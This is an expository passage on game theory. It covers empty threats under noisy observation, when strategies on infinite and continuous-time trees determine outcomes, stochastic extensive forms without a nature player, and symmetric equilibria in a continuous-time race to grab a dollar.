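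Greinecker and colleagues apply sequential equilibrium to two firms that choose quantities in turn. If the second firm sees the first firm's output exactly, the first gains by committing to a large output. Kyle Bagwell found in 1995 that noise in what the second firm sees can remove this advantage. In Giovanni Maggi's version, where quantities vary continuously, both firms produce the same quantities in every pure Nash equilibrium as they would if they chose simultaneously. When the noise is small, however, such an equilibrium requires the second firm to respond to signs of a large output with a quantity that isn't optimal against any output that could have produced those signs. Greinecker and colleagues show that sequential equilibrium excludes these responses. As the noise shrinks, the first firm's expected profit in every sequential equilibrium is nearly as high as under perfect observation,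 or higher. Maggi's result implies that at least one firm must randomise in these equilibria.

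## When strategies on a general tree determine an outcome

Every test for empty threats so far compares a player's payoff from one plan with the payoff from another. These comparisons assume that the players' plans together determine one outcome, or one probability distribution over outcomes. In a finite tree the plans always do, because we can follow them from node to node until the game ends. If players decide infinitely often, there may be no next node to go to, and the plans after a deviation can be consistent with many outcomes or none.

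### Two rules in continuous time

Suppose one player chooses 0 or 1 at every real time $t \ge 0$ and remembers all her earlier choices. An outcome is a path, meaning a function $f$ that gives her choice $f(t)$ at each time. She starts with 0 and then follows one of two rules:

1. Choose 1 if you have already chosen 1. Otherwise choose 0.
2. Choose 1 if you have chosen only 0 since the start. Otherwise choose 0.

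If she decided only once a second, the first rule would produce 0 forever, and the second would produce 0, then a single 1, then 0 forever.

In continuous time, infinitely many paths fit the first rule. The path that is 0 forever fits, and so does, for any $r \ge 0$, the path $f_r$ that is 0 up to and including time $r$ and 1 at every later time. At times up to $r$ she has not yet chosen 1, so 0 is correct. At any time $t > r$ she has already chosen 1, for instance halfway between $r$ and $t$, so 1 is correct. Choosing 1 for the first time would break the rule, but $f_r$ has no first moment at which she chooses 1.

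No path fits the second rule. The rule requires her to choose 1 at every time after the start if she has chosen only 0 until then, so the path that is always 0 doesn't fit. A path that fits must therefore contain a 1 at some time $t > 0$, and the rule allows this only if all her earlier choices were 0. But then she chose 0 at time $t/2$ after choosing only 0 before it, when the rule required her to choose 1.

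Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, give both examples with 0 and 1 exchanged. As Kern (2014), in *Four Essays on Decision and Game Theory*, points out, the first problem affects grim trigger. If two players in a continuous-time prisoner's dilemma both cooperate until someone has defected, their strategies fit eternal cooperation, but also cooperation up to any time $T$ and mutual defection afterwards. Suppose cooperation pays each player at a rate of 2, mutual defection pays at a rate of 1, and players discount the future at rate $\rho$. Each player then gets

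$$\int_0^T 2e^{-\rho t}\,dt + \int_T^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{2 - e^{-\rho T}}{\rho},$$

which can be anything from $1/\rho$ up to $2/\rho$, depending on $T$. We can't say whether deviating from grim trigger pays, because following it has no definite payoff.

The trouble arises even without a continuum of times. It occurs if the player decides only at time 0 and at the times $\dots, \frac14, \frac13, \frac12, 1$, because there is no first decision time after 0. If she instead decides at $0, \frac12, \frac23, \frac34, \dots$ and then at 1, each rule gives exactly one path. In general, the trouble comes from decision times that accumulate just after a moment, not just before one.

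### Nodes and choices as sets of outcomes

To find out which games have this problem, we need a definition of a tree that doesn't assume a next node. In decision theory, an act is a function from states to consequences. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2003), in *Trees and Decisions*, object that an abstract graph has no states on which to define such a function, so they build the tree from the set $W$ of possible outcomes. A node is the set of outcomes still possible there, the root is $W$, and a decision narrows this set.

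In the entry game where the incumbent can't tell whether the entrant came in by In1 or In2, there are five outcomes, $W = \{o, a_1, f_1, a_2, f_2\}$, where $o$ is staying out and, for example, $f_2$ is a fight after In2. The incumbent decides at the nodes $x_1 = \{a_1, f_1\}$ and $x_2 = \{a_2, f_2\}$, each of which is the set of outcomes still possible at that point. Rapsch calls this the refined partitions approach because later decisions divide the outcomes more finely.

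The sets form a game tree if they meet three conditions:

1. Any two nodes are either disjoint or nested.
2. For any two outcomes, each belongs to some node that does not contain the other.
3. The nodes in any nested collection have at least one outcome in common.

Each outcome then corresponds to exactly one complete path through the tree, even if the path is infinite.

Choices are also sets of outcomes. The incumbent's choice to fight is $\{f_1, f_2\}$, and making it at $x_1$ leaves $x_1 \cap \{f_1, f_2\} = \{f_1\}$. A choice $c$ is available at a node $x$ if play can pass directly from $x$ into $c$. Formally, $c$ must contain a node $y$ such that the nodes that include $y$ but do not lie inside $c$ are exactly $x$ and its predecessors. Fighting is available at both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and these two nodes are the incumbent's information set. The modeller therefore does not have to add information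 sets separately, and only has to require that if two choices of one player are available at the same node, they are disjoint and available at exactly the same nodes.

Several players can act at one node. If Anne and Bob pick heads or tails simultaneously, the root $\{HH, HT, TH, TT\}$ is the only decision node. Anne's choice of heads is $\{HH, HT\}$, Bob's choice of tails is $\{HT, TT\}$, and their intersection is the outcome $HT$. The tree doesn't need the usual device of letting one player move first and hiding the move from the other.

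The definition has three further requirements. Simultaneous choices must always have an outcome in common. For any two disjoint nodes, some player must have disjoint choices, each containing one of the nodes. A player who decides at a node must be able to keep any given later node open. This last requirement excludes the absent-minded driver. Continuing at the first exit must keep both home and the motel possible, while continuing at the second must rule out home, so the same set of outcomes cannot represent continuing at both.

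The continuous-time problem meets all of these requirements. Its node at time $t$ on a path $f$ contains every path that agrees with $f$ before $t$, and choosing 1 there keeps only those with a 1 at time $t$. It is always clear who can do what, yet the second rule produces no outcome. In Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's terms, the rules of this game are complete but not consistent.

### Histories and well-posedness

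Let $s_i(x)$ be the choice that player $i$ makes at node $x$ under the pure strategy $s_i$. An outcome $w$ is compatible with a strategy profile $s$ if no player's choice along the way discards it:

$$w \in s_i(x) \quad \text{for every decision node } x \text{ containing } w \text{ and every player } i \text{ who moves at } x.$$

This defines precisely when a path fits a rule. In the entry game, only the path $o$ is compatible with the profile (Out, Fight), because the entrant's choice of Out at the root rules out every other path.

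To evaluate the threat, we must start after the entrant has come in. A history $h$ is a nested collection of nodes that includes all predecessors of its members and isn't a complete path. Let $W(h)$ be the set of outcomes still possible after $h$, meaning those that belong to every node in $h$. An outcome in $W(h)$ is compatible with $s$ after $h$ if it passes the same test at all decision nodes inside $W(h)$, whatever the players did earlier. After the history consisting of the root and $x_1$, the profile (Out, Fight) leads to $f_1$, which we can compare with $a_1$, the outcome if the incumbent accommodates.

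A history need not have a last node. For example, in continuous time, the nodes that a path passes before noon form a history, but none of them is the last. A history also need not lead to the start of a subgame, as $x_1$ shows.

An extensive form is well-posed if three things hold after every history $h$:

1. Every outcome in $W(h)$ is compatible with at least one strategy profile.
2. Every strategy profile has at least one compatible outcome in $W(h)$.
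3. No strategy profile has more than one.

In continuous time, the first rule violates part 3 and the second violates part 2. The absent-minded driver's problem would violate part 1, because no pure strategy takes him home. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that part 1 always holds under their definition, which excludes the driver's problem.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger construct a tree on which every strategy has an outcome from the root, but one strategy has none after a certain history, so checking only from the root is not enough. A player could use that strategy as a threat, and nobody could say what would happen if the player carried it out.

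### Which trees pass the test

Whether a form is well-posed depends mostly on the shape of the tree. Three properties matter, and the example of a player who only decides when to stop illustrates each of them.

A tree is *weakly up-discrete* if, after any decision node, every way of continuing has a first node. Suppose a player can stop at time 0 and, if she doesn't, gets further chances at $\dots, \frac14, \frac13, \frac12$. This tree is not weakly up-discrete, because there is no first chance after time 0. If she plans to continue at 0 and stop at every later chance, her plan has no outcome. To stop at $\frac14$, for instance, she would have to pass up the chance at $\frac15$, where she also planned to stop.

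A tree is *coherent* if, after any history that has no last node, at least one way of continuing has a first node. Suppose the chances to stop come at $\frac12, \frac23, \frac34, \dots$, approaching time 1, and then at $\dots, \frac54, \frac43, \frac32$, with none at time 1. Every decision has a next one, so the tree is weakly up-discrete. But it is not coherent, because the history of continuing at every chance before time 1 has no last node, and what follows has no first node. If a player plans to continue at every chance before time 1 and stop at every chance after time 1, the plan has no outcome.

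A tree is *regular* if every node except the root either comes directly after another node or contains exactly the outcomes that all its predecessors have in common. Suppose a player can stop at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and if she never stops, the outcome is either $A$ or $B$. The predecessors of the terminal node $\{A\}$ have both $A$ and $B$ in common, so this tree isn't regular. Nobody ever chooses between $A$ and $B$, and the plan never to stop is compatible with both.

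If a tree has all three properties, every extensive form on it is well-posed. A tree is *up-discrete* if, after any history, every way of continuing has a first node. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that a regular tree is up-discrete exactly when it is weakly up-discrete and coherent, so a tree has all three properties exactly when it is regular and up-discrete.

They first stated the converse too, that only such trees give well-posed forms. *Comment on "Trees and extensive forms"* (Alós-Ferrer, Kern and Ritzberger 2011), reprinted in Kern's dissertation, corrected this with a counterexample. A different player acts at each real time $t$ and never learns what anyone else has done. Each strategy is then a single action and a profile is a path, so every profile has exactly one outcome even though the tree is not up-discrete. Because these players can't react to anything, they avoid the trouble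 with the two rules, which arises when a player reacts to her own past.

The converse does hold for forms in which, in addition, any two disjoint nodes are both contained in an earlier node where a single player chooses between them. The two-rule problem lacks this property. The player makes the same choices on the path that is always 0 and on $f_r$ up to and including time $r$, and at any later time the two paths have already separated. She never faces a decision between them, which is why the first rule cannot determine which one results.

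Nearly all games in the literature pass the test. In a repeated game, or in bargaining with alternating offers, every decision node except the root has an immediate predecessor. *Large extensive form games* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2013) uses the resulting predecessor function to characterise a simpler class of forms for applications. A tree can pass the test without such a function, though. In a game by Aumann and Sergiu Hart, players talk for infinitely many rounds and then take one more step. That step has no immediate predecessor, but the tree is still regular and up-discrete.

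### What this means for continuous time

The tree of the continuous-time problem is regular and coherent. It fails only weak up-discreteness, because after a decision at time $t$ there is no next time. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, proves more generally that games whose outcomes are paths of actions over time, including games in which a random scenario selects the tree, are well-posed if and only if the time axis is essentially well-ordered. A time axis is well-ordered if every nonempty set of times has an earliest member.

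A well-ordered set of real times is countable, because the gap between each time and the next contains a rational number that belongs to no other gap. So players can make at most countably many decisions on any one path. But different paths can have different decision times, so any real number can be a decision time on some path.

Treating continuous time as the limit of ever shorter periods solves the problem only for some strategies. It works for the first rule, since the player chooses 0 forever however short the periods are. Under the second rule, she chooses 1 only in the period after the start. As the periods shrink, the time of that choice moves towards time 0, when she has already chosen 0. Other strategies have no limit at all. If a player cooperates in odd periods and defects in even ones, shortening the periods makes the switching faster without approaching a definite path.

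In 1989 Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe combined such approximations with limits on the strategies that players may use. Stinchcombe asked in 1992 how few strategies one has to exclude. As Kern describes the result, players may change their actions only at a well-ordered set of times, and strategies must meet two conditions:

1. At any point it must be possible to identify the next time at which the strategy calls for a change.
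2. A player may make only finitely many changes at any one moment.

The first condition excludes the second rule. As long as the player keeps choosing 0, that rule requires a change at every time after the start, and there is no earliest such time. Every profile of the remaining strategies leads to exactly one outcome after every history. Stinchcombe also showed that this set of strategies is as large as possible. Weakening the first condition for even one player, or the second for all players at once, allows profiles that have no outcome or more than one.

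It is easy to restrict strategies too little. In a bargaining model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, players can make an offer at any time and must then stay quiet for a while. This pause does not guarantee an outcome, because a bargainer who plans to make an offer whenever nobody has made one yet is in the same position as the player following the second rule. Perry and Reny therefore require a pause after every decision, including a decision to stay quiet.

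### The objection to restricting strategies

If the modeller fixes the tree first and then forbids some strategies, the tree alone no longer determines which choices a player may make. Suppose that strategies must keep every new action for some positive length of time. A player may then switch to 1 at noon only if she will still choose 1 just after noon. Rapsch objects that such restrictions make the availability of a choice depend on future decisions, whereas an extensive form is meant to state what a player can do at each moment given what has already happened.

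An empty threat can pass the test if, for technical reasons, the modeller has removed the plan that would serve the threatener better. Kern raises the same worry about equilibrium in general, and adds that without a proper extensive form we can't tell what the subgames are.

A restriction can also interfere with plans for situations that the strategy itself rules out. Kern gives an example from James Bergin's framework, in which a strategy must stick to what it prescribes for a short time. Suppose a player has chosen 0 so far and plans to switch to 1 at time 42, but wants to stay at 0 if she somehow fails to switch. Bergin's conditions don't allow this. Because her strategy calls for 1 at time 42, it must keep calling for 1 for a short while afterward, even on the path where she missed the switch. Yet subgame perfection is meant to examine such plans.

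### Waiting times as part of the game

Alós-Ferrer and Kern (2015), in *Repeated games in continuous time as extensive form games*, call restricting strategies a "second-best" solution. Their own solution is to put the delay into the tree. It works as follows:

1. At time 0 every player chooses an action and then a waiting time, which can be any positive number.
2. When a player's waiting time runs out, the player can change action or keep the old one.
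3. If somebody changes action at time $t$, the players who did not can react immediately after $t$.
4. Everyone who has had a chance to act then chooses a new waiting time.

Players observe each other's actions but not each other's waiting times. A player can choose waiting times of $\frac12, \frac14, \frac18$ and so on, so that her decisions accumulate towards time 1, and she then decides again at time 1. Decisions never accumulate towards an earlier moment. The tree is regular and up-discrete, so every strategy profile has exactly one outcome without any restriction on strategies. The player now chooses at noon whether to commit to an action, and that commitment no longer depends on what she does later.

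Grim trigger determines a single outcome in this game, which is eternal cooperation. A player can switch immediately after time $T$, rather than at $T$, only in reaction to another player's change at $T$, so the players cannot cooperate up to $T$ and then both defect spontaneously.

The second rule becomes a choice of how long to wait. If the player waits for $\varepsilon > 0$ and then switches, the outcome is 0 before time $\varepsilon$ and 1 from then until any later change. But if she wants to switch as early as possible, she has no best plan, because there is no smallest positive number. Well-posedness guarantees that every plan has a definite result, but not that a best plan exists.

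Alós-Ferrer and Kern also show that restricting strategies can be harmless. They define a restricted class similar to Stinchcombe's and prove that it is equivalent to their game. Each restricted strategy corresponds to strategies with waiting times that produce the same paths of actions, and vice versa. A restriction is harmless if it describes what players can do in some proper tree, and the modeller has to show this case by case.

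Waiting times are realistic for people, who cannot revise their decisions infinitely often. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, had to develop new laboratory methods to remove the natural inertia from their subjects' decisions. The assumption is restrictive in other applications, because a player who must keep each action for some time can't change it continuously. A firm can raise its price in many small steps, for example, but not smoothly. A fixed waiting time is also awkward when demand or prices fluctuate at random, since the player may want to respond at once to something that happens during the wait.

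## Chance without a nature player: stochastic extensive forms

Game theorists usually put random demand or prices into a game tree by having an auxiliary player, called nature, make the random moves. Rapsch traces this device to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who very strictly applied the principle that the rules of a game must be complete. They treated all uncertainty as uncertainty about what some player does, so they modeled chance events as the choices of a virtual player and called the real players "personal".

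John Harsanyi later used nature for games in which players don't know one another's payoffs or available actions. The rules of such a game seem incomplete, and Harsanyi completed them by having nature choose the unknown facts at the root of the tree and then give each player a signal about the result. In the chain-store game with a possibly tough chain, for example, nature makes the chain tough with probability $\varepsilon$, and only the chain observes the result. The entrants' ignorance of the chain's payoffs is then imperfect information about nature's move.

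If the game proceeds in separate periods, nature can produce practically any random process by drawing the first value, then the second with probabilities that depend on the first, and so on.

### Why nature cannot play Brownian motion

Continuous-time models in economics and finance often let a price follow Brownian motion, a random continuous path whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance equal to the length of its period. With probability 1, the path is not constant over any period, however short. Modelers may use Brownian motion just because it is a convenient way to let new information arrive after unpredictably short delays, even if they don't believe that prices really behave like this.

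Suppose nature produces the path by choosing a real number at every time $t \ge 0$ and remembers all its earlier choices. Its strategies then include both the continuous-time rule that fits infinitely many paths and the one that fits none. Rapsch points out that the form is therefore not well-posed.

Ignoring those strategies is not enough, even though the modeller decides what nature does. Suppose nature produces a Brownian path moment by moment. The path is continuous, so its value at any time $t > 0$ is the limit of its earlier values, which nature remembers. Nature therefore has nothing left to draw at any such time. Its rule is to choose the limit of its own past choices, and every continuous path with the right starting value fits that rule.

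Nature could instead draw a whole path at the start and follow it whatever happens, but then its memory serves no purpose. Rapsch considers removing the memory by putting all of nature's decision points at time $t$ into one information set. Each of nature's strategies is then a path, and the problem disappears. Rapsch objects, partly as a matter of taste, that it is odd to make nature forgetful for technical reasons and that recall has nothing to do with generating randomness.

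A more serious objection is that, in a tree, another player who observes nature's path may react to it in any way, even one so irregular that the event "this player goes left" has no probability. Continuous-time models exclude such reactions by assumption, and adding a nature player does not explain that assumption.

Nature can still play some continuous-time processes, such as the number of customers who have arrived so far, which stays at each value for a while before it jumps. Such processes fit into the games with waiting times that Alós-Ferrer and Kern constructed.

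### One draw and many trees

In *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I*, Rapsch (2024) replaces the nature player with a single random draw. The draw settles everything that no player chooses, such as the whole path of a price. Players don't see the result at the start, but they learn more about it as the game goes on. Probability theory already treats random processes this way. The timing of the draw makes no difference to the players, because they can only act on what they know about the result when they move.

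Each possible result of the draw is an exogenous scenario. Let $\Omega$ be the set of scenarios, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be a collection of subsets of $\Omega$, called events, to which players may later assign probabilities. The form contains no probabilities. The modeller adds them as part of the players' beliefs, along with the payoffs.

A game with two scenarios, two stages and two actions is enough to illustrate all the definitions, and Rapsch also uses one. Suppose the weather is either rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). Ann chooses L or R, and then Bob chooses L or R. The set of scenarios is $\Omega = \{r, s\}$, and there are eight outcomes, from $rLL$ to $sRR$, written as the weather, then Ann's choice, then Bob's.

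Every scenario has its own decision tree. As in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's theory, a node is the set of outcomes still possible there, so the rain tree starts at $\{rLL, rLR, rRL, rRR\}$ and the sun tree at $\{sLL, sLR, sRL, sRR\}$. The two trees form a decision forest.

So far nothing connects Bob's decision after L in the rain with his decision after L in the sun. If he doesn't know the weather, he should face these as one decision. Random moves provide the connection. A random move $\mathbf{x}$ is a function that assigns to each scenario $\omega$ in some event $D_{\mathbf{x}}$ a decision node $\mathbf{x}(\omega)$ in that scenario's tree. Every decision node must belong to some random move. A forest with random moves is a stochastic decision forest. The example has three random moves:

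| Random move | In rain | In sun |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{x}_0$: Ann decides | $\{rLL, rLR, rRL, rRR\}$ | $\{sLL, sLR, sRL, sRR\}$ |
| $\mathbf{x}_L$: Bob decides after L | $\{rLL, rLR\}$ | $\{sLL, sLR\}$ |
| $\mathbf{x}_R$: Bob decides after R | $\{rRL, rRR\}$ | $\{sRL, sRR\}$ |

A random move need not exist in every scenario. If R ended the game whenever it rained, $\mathbf{x}_R$ would exist only when it was sunny, so Bob would know that it was sunny if he had to move there. The order of random moves can also vary. In Gilboa's version of the absent-minded driver, chance decides which of two agents reaches the first exit, so agent 1's random move comes before agent 2's in some scenarios and after it in others.

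Players cannot influence the scenario. If their actions affect the odds of an event, the modeller has to describe that effect separately. For example, in Luttmer and Mariotti's game without an equilibrium, chance draws $x$ from an interval whose width depends on the first two players' choices, $a_1$ and $a_2$. We can let the scenario be a number $u$ between −1 and 1 and set $x = (2 - a_1 - a_2)u$.

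### What players learn about the scenario

In a finite tree, a player's information divides the possibilities into groups, and the player can't tell apart the possibilities within a group. For information about the scenario, Rapsch uses a more flexible object from probability theory, the sigma-algebra, which is a collection of events that includes $\Omega$, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of its members. At the random move $\mathbf{x}$, the player knows whether each event in the sigma-algebra $\mathcal{F}_{\mathbf{x}}$ holds.

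In the example, Bob's sigma-algebra is $\{\emptyset, \Omega\}$ if he doesn't know the weather and $\{\emptyset, \{r\}, \{s\}, \Omega\}$ if he does. With finitely many scenarios, a sigma-algebra is equivalent to a division of the scenarios into groups. With a continuum of scenarios, it can express more. If we divided an interval into single points and allowed all unions of them, every set of points would be an event, but the uniform distribution cannot give every set a probability. The usual sigma-algebra on an interval contains each point and each smaller interval but leaves out the sets that cause this problem.

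A filtration is a family of sigma-algebras $\mathcal{F}_t$, one for each time $t$, in which each sigma-algebra contains all the earlier ones, so nothing learned is forgotten. For a Brownian price, $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains the events that an observer can confirm or rule out from the path up to time $t$, such as "the price has exceeded 100 by time $t$".

Rapsch attaches the sigma-algebras to random moves instead of times, so what players learn can depend on what they have done. Suppose Ann makes both moves in the example and never forgets the weather once she knows it. Then there are five possibilities: she knows the weather from the start, she never learns it, or she learns it between her two moves, which may happen whatever she chose first, only after L, or only after R. If she learns it only after L, she may choose L to learn the weather.

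The same feature helps with Luttmer and Mariotti's game, where players 3 and 4 see $x$. If $a_1 + a_2$ is below 2, they can work out $u$ from $x$. If both choices are 1, $x$ is 0 whatever $u$ is, so they learn nothing about $u$. If they also saw $u$ in that case, they would have the shared random signal that Harris, Reny and Robson add to restore equilibrium.

### Choices that fit what a player knows

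A choice is a set of outcomes, made up of whole nodes, and it can extend across scenarios. Bob's choice "L in rain, R in sun" is the set $\{rLL, rRL, sLR, sRR\}$. He can only make this choice if he knows the weather. To state this as a condition, the modeller first lists some simple reference choices, here "L" and "R". Let $P(c)$ be the set of nodes at which a choice $c$ is available. Then $c$ is adapted if

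$$\{\omega \in D_{\mathbf{x}} : \mathbf{x}(\omega) \in P(c \cap c')\} \in \mathcal{F}_{\mathbf{x}}$$

for each of the player's random moves $\mathbf{x}$ where $c$ is available and each reference choice $c'$ there. The set on the left contains the scenarios in which making the choice $c$ can amount to making the choice $c'$, and the player has to know whether the actual scenario is one of them.

Bob's weather-dependent choice and the reference choice "L" share the outcomes $rLL$ and $rRL$, both in the rain, so the set of scenarios is $\{r\}$. This set belongs to Bob's sigma-algebra if he knows the weather, but not if he doesn't. Comparing the plain choice "L" with itself gives all of $\Omega$, and comparing it with "R" gives the empty set, so Bob can always make the plain choice.

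Each choice must also be available in all scenarios of a random move or in none, because players have to know what they can do. A strategy then assigns to each of a player's information sets an adapted choice available there.

For games in which players choose actions over time, Rapsch proves that this condition agrees with the usual one in probability theory. Suppose a player wants to take action $g(\omega)$ in scenario $\omega$. Under some conditions on the available actions, the choice is adapted exactly when $g$ is measurable, meaning that for every measurable set $B$ of actions, the event that $g(\omega)$ is in $B$ belongs to the player's sigma-algebra. Continuous-time models impose measurability as a technical assumption, but here it follows from the idea that players can't act on what they don't know.

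### The six axioms

A stochastic extensive form combines a stochastic decision forest with a set of players and, for each player, sigma-algebras, reference choices and adapted choices. Rapsch imposes six requirements, four of which apply Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's requirements to each tree in the forest. A player's alternatives at a node must be mutually exclusive and available at exactly the same nodes. Simultaneous choices must always leave at least one outcome possible, and a player must be able to keep any given later node open. If two nodes in a tree have no outcome in common, some player must have decided between them at a single earlier node.

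The other two axioms matter only if there is more than one scenario. One requires that a player also has every adapted choice that can be made by following one of their existing choices in each scenario. For example, if Bob knows the weather and can choose "L" or "R", he can also choose "L in rain, R in sun".

The remaining axiom is that a player knows the same about the scenario, and has the same reference choices, at every random move in an information set. This keeps endogenous and exogenous information consistent. Endogenous information is about what the players have done, and a player's information sets describe it by grouping random moves. Exogenous information is about which scenario holds, and the sigma-algebras describe it. If Bob learns the weather after L but not after R, then $\mathbf{x}_L$ and $\mathbf{x}_R$ can't be in the same information set, because he could infer what Ann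 had done from whether he knew the weather.

Bob's position in the example depends on both kinds of information:

| What Bob knows when he moves | Information sets | Choices at each | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann's move | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The weather | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Ann's move, and the weather only after L | 2 | 4 after L, 2 after R | 8 |

In the stochastic extensive form, Bob has more information sets if he sees Ann's move and more choices at each one if he knows the weather. The traditional tree, in which nature picks the weather first, gives the same numbers of strategies. If Bob knows both facts, he has four information sets in that tree with two actions at each, and so again $2^4 = 16$ strategies. In a finite game like this one, the stochastic form is another way of describing the same situation. It becomes useful when the scenarios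 are, for example, Brownian paths, which a nature player with perfect recall can't produce.

### One outcome in each scenario

Rapsch proves that a stochastic extensive form is well-posed exactly when each scenario's tree is well-posed with the players' choices restricted to it. This is because each outcome belongs to a single scenario, so all the nodes that contain it are in one tree. We only have to look at those nodes to test whether the outcome is compatible with the players' strategies.

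If Ann chooses L and Bob chooses "L in rain, R in sun", the outcome is $rLL$ in the rain tree and $sLR$ in the sun tree. In general, a strategy profile in a well-posed form gives a function from scenarios to outcomes. Once players have beliefs about the scenario, they can calculate expected payoffs from this function.

By the theorem, noise, however irregular its paths, cannot make a form ill-posed, nor can it make a form well-posed if the players' decisions fail to determine an outcome on some tree. The condition applies to every scenario, including any to which the players would give probability zero, because the form contains no probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's test then applies to each tree separately. Since one player decides between any two disjoint nodes here, the form is well-posed if and only if every tree is regular and up-discrete.

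### Random noise and decisions over time

In most applications an outcome consists of a scenario and a path of actions, one action per player at each time. Rapsch builds stochastic extensive forms from such paths. A node at time $t$ contains all outcomes with the same scenario and the same actions before $t$. The possible paths may differ between scenarios, as when a player holds an option to buy shares that lapses once the share price crosses a barrier.

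This works only if players' simultaneous actions combine freely and any two different paths in one scenario have a first time at which they differ. The second condition can fail in continuous time. For example, one path may always be 0 while another is 0 up to and including time 1 and 1 at every later time.

Rapsch's second 2024 paper proves that these forms are well-posed whenever the time axis is well-ordered. It describes this condition as sufficient but not necessary, and cites Alós-Ferrer and Kern's game with waiting times as a well-posed form in continuous time.

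Rapsch adds the converse in the 2025 thesis. It holds if, at every time on the axis, some node still leaves at least two outcomes open, so that some player may still have something to decide. If the axis is not well-ordered, some set of times has no earliest member. The nodes at those times along a single path then have no first node either, so the tree is not up-discrete. The condition only excludes times after the game is over in every scenario, when the shape of the time axis no longer matters.

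Alós-Ferrer and Kern's game is not a counterexample, because it is not one of the forms that Rapsch builds from paths. In those forms, the set of possible outcomes must keep shrinking until only one outcome is left. In Alós-Ferrer and Kern's game, the set stays the same for some time after the players have chosen their waiting times.

The theory covers a firm that sets its price every morning while demand follows a Brownian path. On each morning, the firm's sigma-algebra contains all events determined by the demand path so far. The firm can plan to cut its price if demand has dropped below some level at any time since the previous morning. Every combination of such plans leads to exactly one path of prices for each path of demand. But the firm can't cut its price at the moment demand reaches that level, unless that moment is one of its decision times.

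### Random choices as private signals

Allowing players to randomise requires no addition to the model, because the scenario can include the results of their own coin tosses. Let the scenario in the example consist of the weather and a number $\xi$ between 0 and 1 that only Bob sees. He can then plan to choose L if $\xi$ is below 1/3 and R otherwise, which is an ordinary adapted choice. If everyone believes $\xi$ is uniformly distributed, Bob chooses L with probability 1/3.

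Rapsch takes this approach from Aumann. What kind of randomisation it produces depends on the players' beliefs about their signals:

- If different players' signals are independent, the players use mixed strategies.
- If one player's signals at different information sets are independent as well, the players use behavioural strategies.
- If players see a common signal, such as a published lottery number, they can correlate their choices.

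In the model of the absent-minded driver, each of the two agents receives a private signal and can use it to decide whether to exit.

On one reading of a mixed strategy, a player draws a plan before the game and must then follow it, whereas a player who sees a signal is free to reconsider. Rapsch notes that this makes no difference in a Nash equilibrium, because the player is willing to follow the draw anyway. But it matters for threats at points that play never reaches. In the entry game, a threat to fight with probability 1/2 is enough to keep the entrant out. With a signal, this becomes a plan to fight if $\xi$ is below 1/2. An incumbent that faces entry after seeing $\xi = 0.3$ is still free to accommodate, and does better by doing so.

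## Continuous time, instant reaction and the race to move first

In the stochastic extensive forms that Rapsch builds from paths of actions, a firm generally can't act the moment demand reaches some level or a rival moves, because it has to wait for its next decision time. This matters most in races to move first, where a player's choice now depends on what the other would do an instant later.

### Grabbing a dollar

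Two players sit in front of a dollar. In each round, each player either grabs it or waits. A player who grabs alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both grab in the same round, each pays a fine of 1. The game ends as soon as anyone grabs, and if nobody ever does, both get 0. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) used this game in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* to illustrate their treatment of continuous time.

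Suppose both players grab with the same probability $p$ in every round. Let $V$ be the value of the game to each of them at the start of a round, and $\delta$ the discount factor. Grabbing gives a player

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2p,$$

and waiting gives $(1-p)\,\delta V$. We can rule out $p = 0$, because a player could then take the dollar without risk, and $p = 1$, because a player would then rather wait than pay the fine. So the players randomise, and both actions must be worth $V$. The equation $V = (1-p)\,\delta V$ then requires $V = 0$, and $1 - 2p = 0$ gives $p = 1/2$.

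This equilibrium is subgame perfect. Against an opponent who grabs with probability 1/2 in each round, every plan has an expected payoff of 0, so no plan does better than another.

In each round, the four combinations of actions are equally likely, and the game continues only if both players wait. The probability that player 1 ends up grabbing alone is therefore

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2\cdot\tfrac14 + \dots = \tfrac13.$$

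The probabilities that player 2 grabs alone and that both grab together are also 1/3 each. The expected fines cancel the expected gains, so each player's expected payoff from the race is zero.

The game also has subgame-perfect equilibria without randomisation. In one, player 1 grabs in every round and player 2 never does. But identical players would first have to settle which of them grabs. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, regard this as a further strategic problem, which a symmetric equilibrium avoids.

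### Why the symmetric equilibrium disappears

Now the players can grab at any real time $t \ge 0$. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over grabbing times. Suppose both players use the same distribution, and let $a$ be the probability that each grabs at time 0.

No symmetric equilibrium exists for any value of $a$. If $a = 1$, both players pay the fine, and either would do better never to grab. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, grabbing at time 0 is worth $1 - 2a$. Waiting a tiny moment longer is worth almost $1 - a$, because the player avoids the collision and loses the dollar with a probability barely above $a$. Neither player would then grab at time 0, which contradicts $a > 0$. If $a = 0$, either player could grab at time 0 and be sure of getting 1. Both would therefore have to expect at least 1 in equilibrium, but there is only one dollar.

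With separate rounds, a player can't escape a collision by waiting, because the opponent is just as likely to grab in the next round. Riedel and Steg note that continuous time has no next round in which the opponent could pose this threat.

Making the rounds shorter doesn't solve the problem. The probability that the game lasts more than ten rounds is $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million, so if a round takes a thousandth of a second, the game is almost certainly over within a hundredth of a second. In the limit, each player grabs at time 0 with certainty, which means they always collide and get −1. But in the game with rounds, however short, they collide only a third of the time and get 0 on average. The limit gives the wrong result because a distribution over real times doesn't record who was first when both players act at almost the same moment.

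### Firms that must not wait

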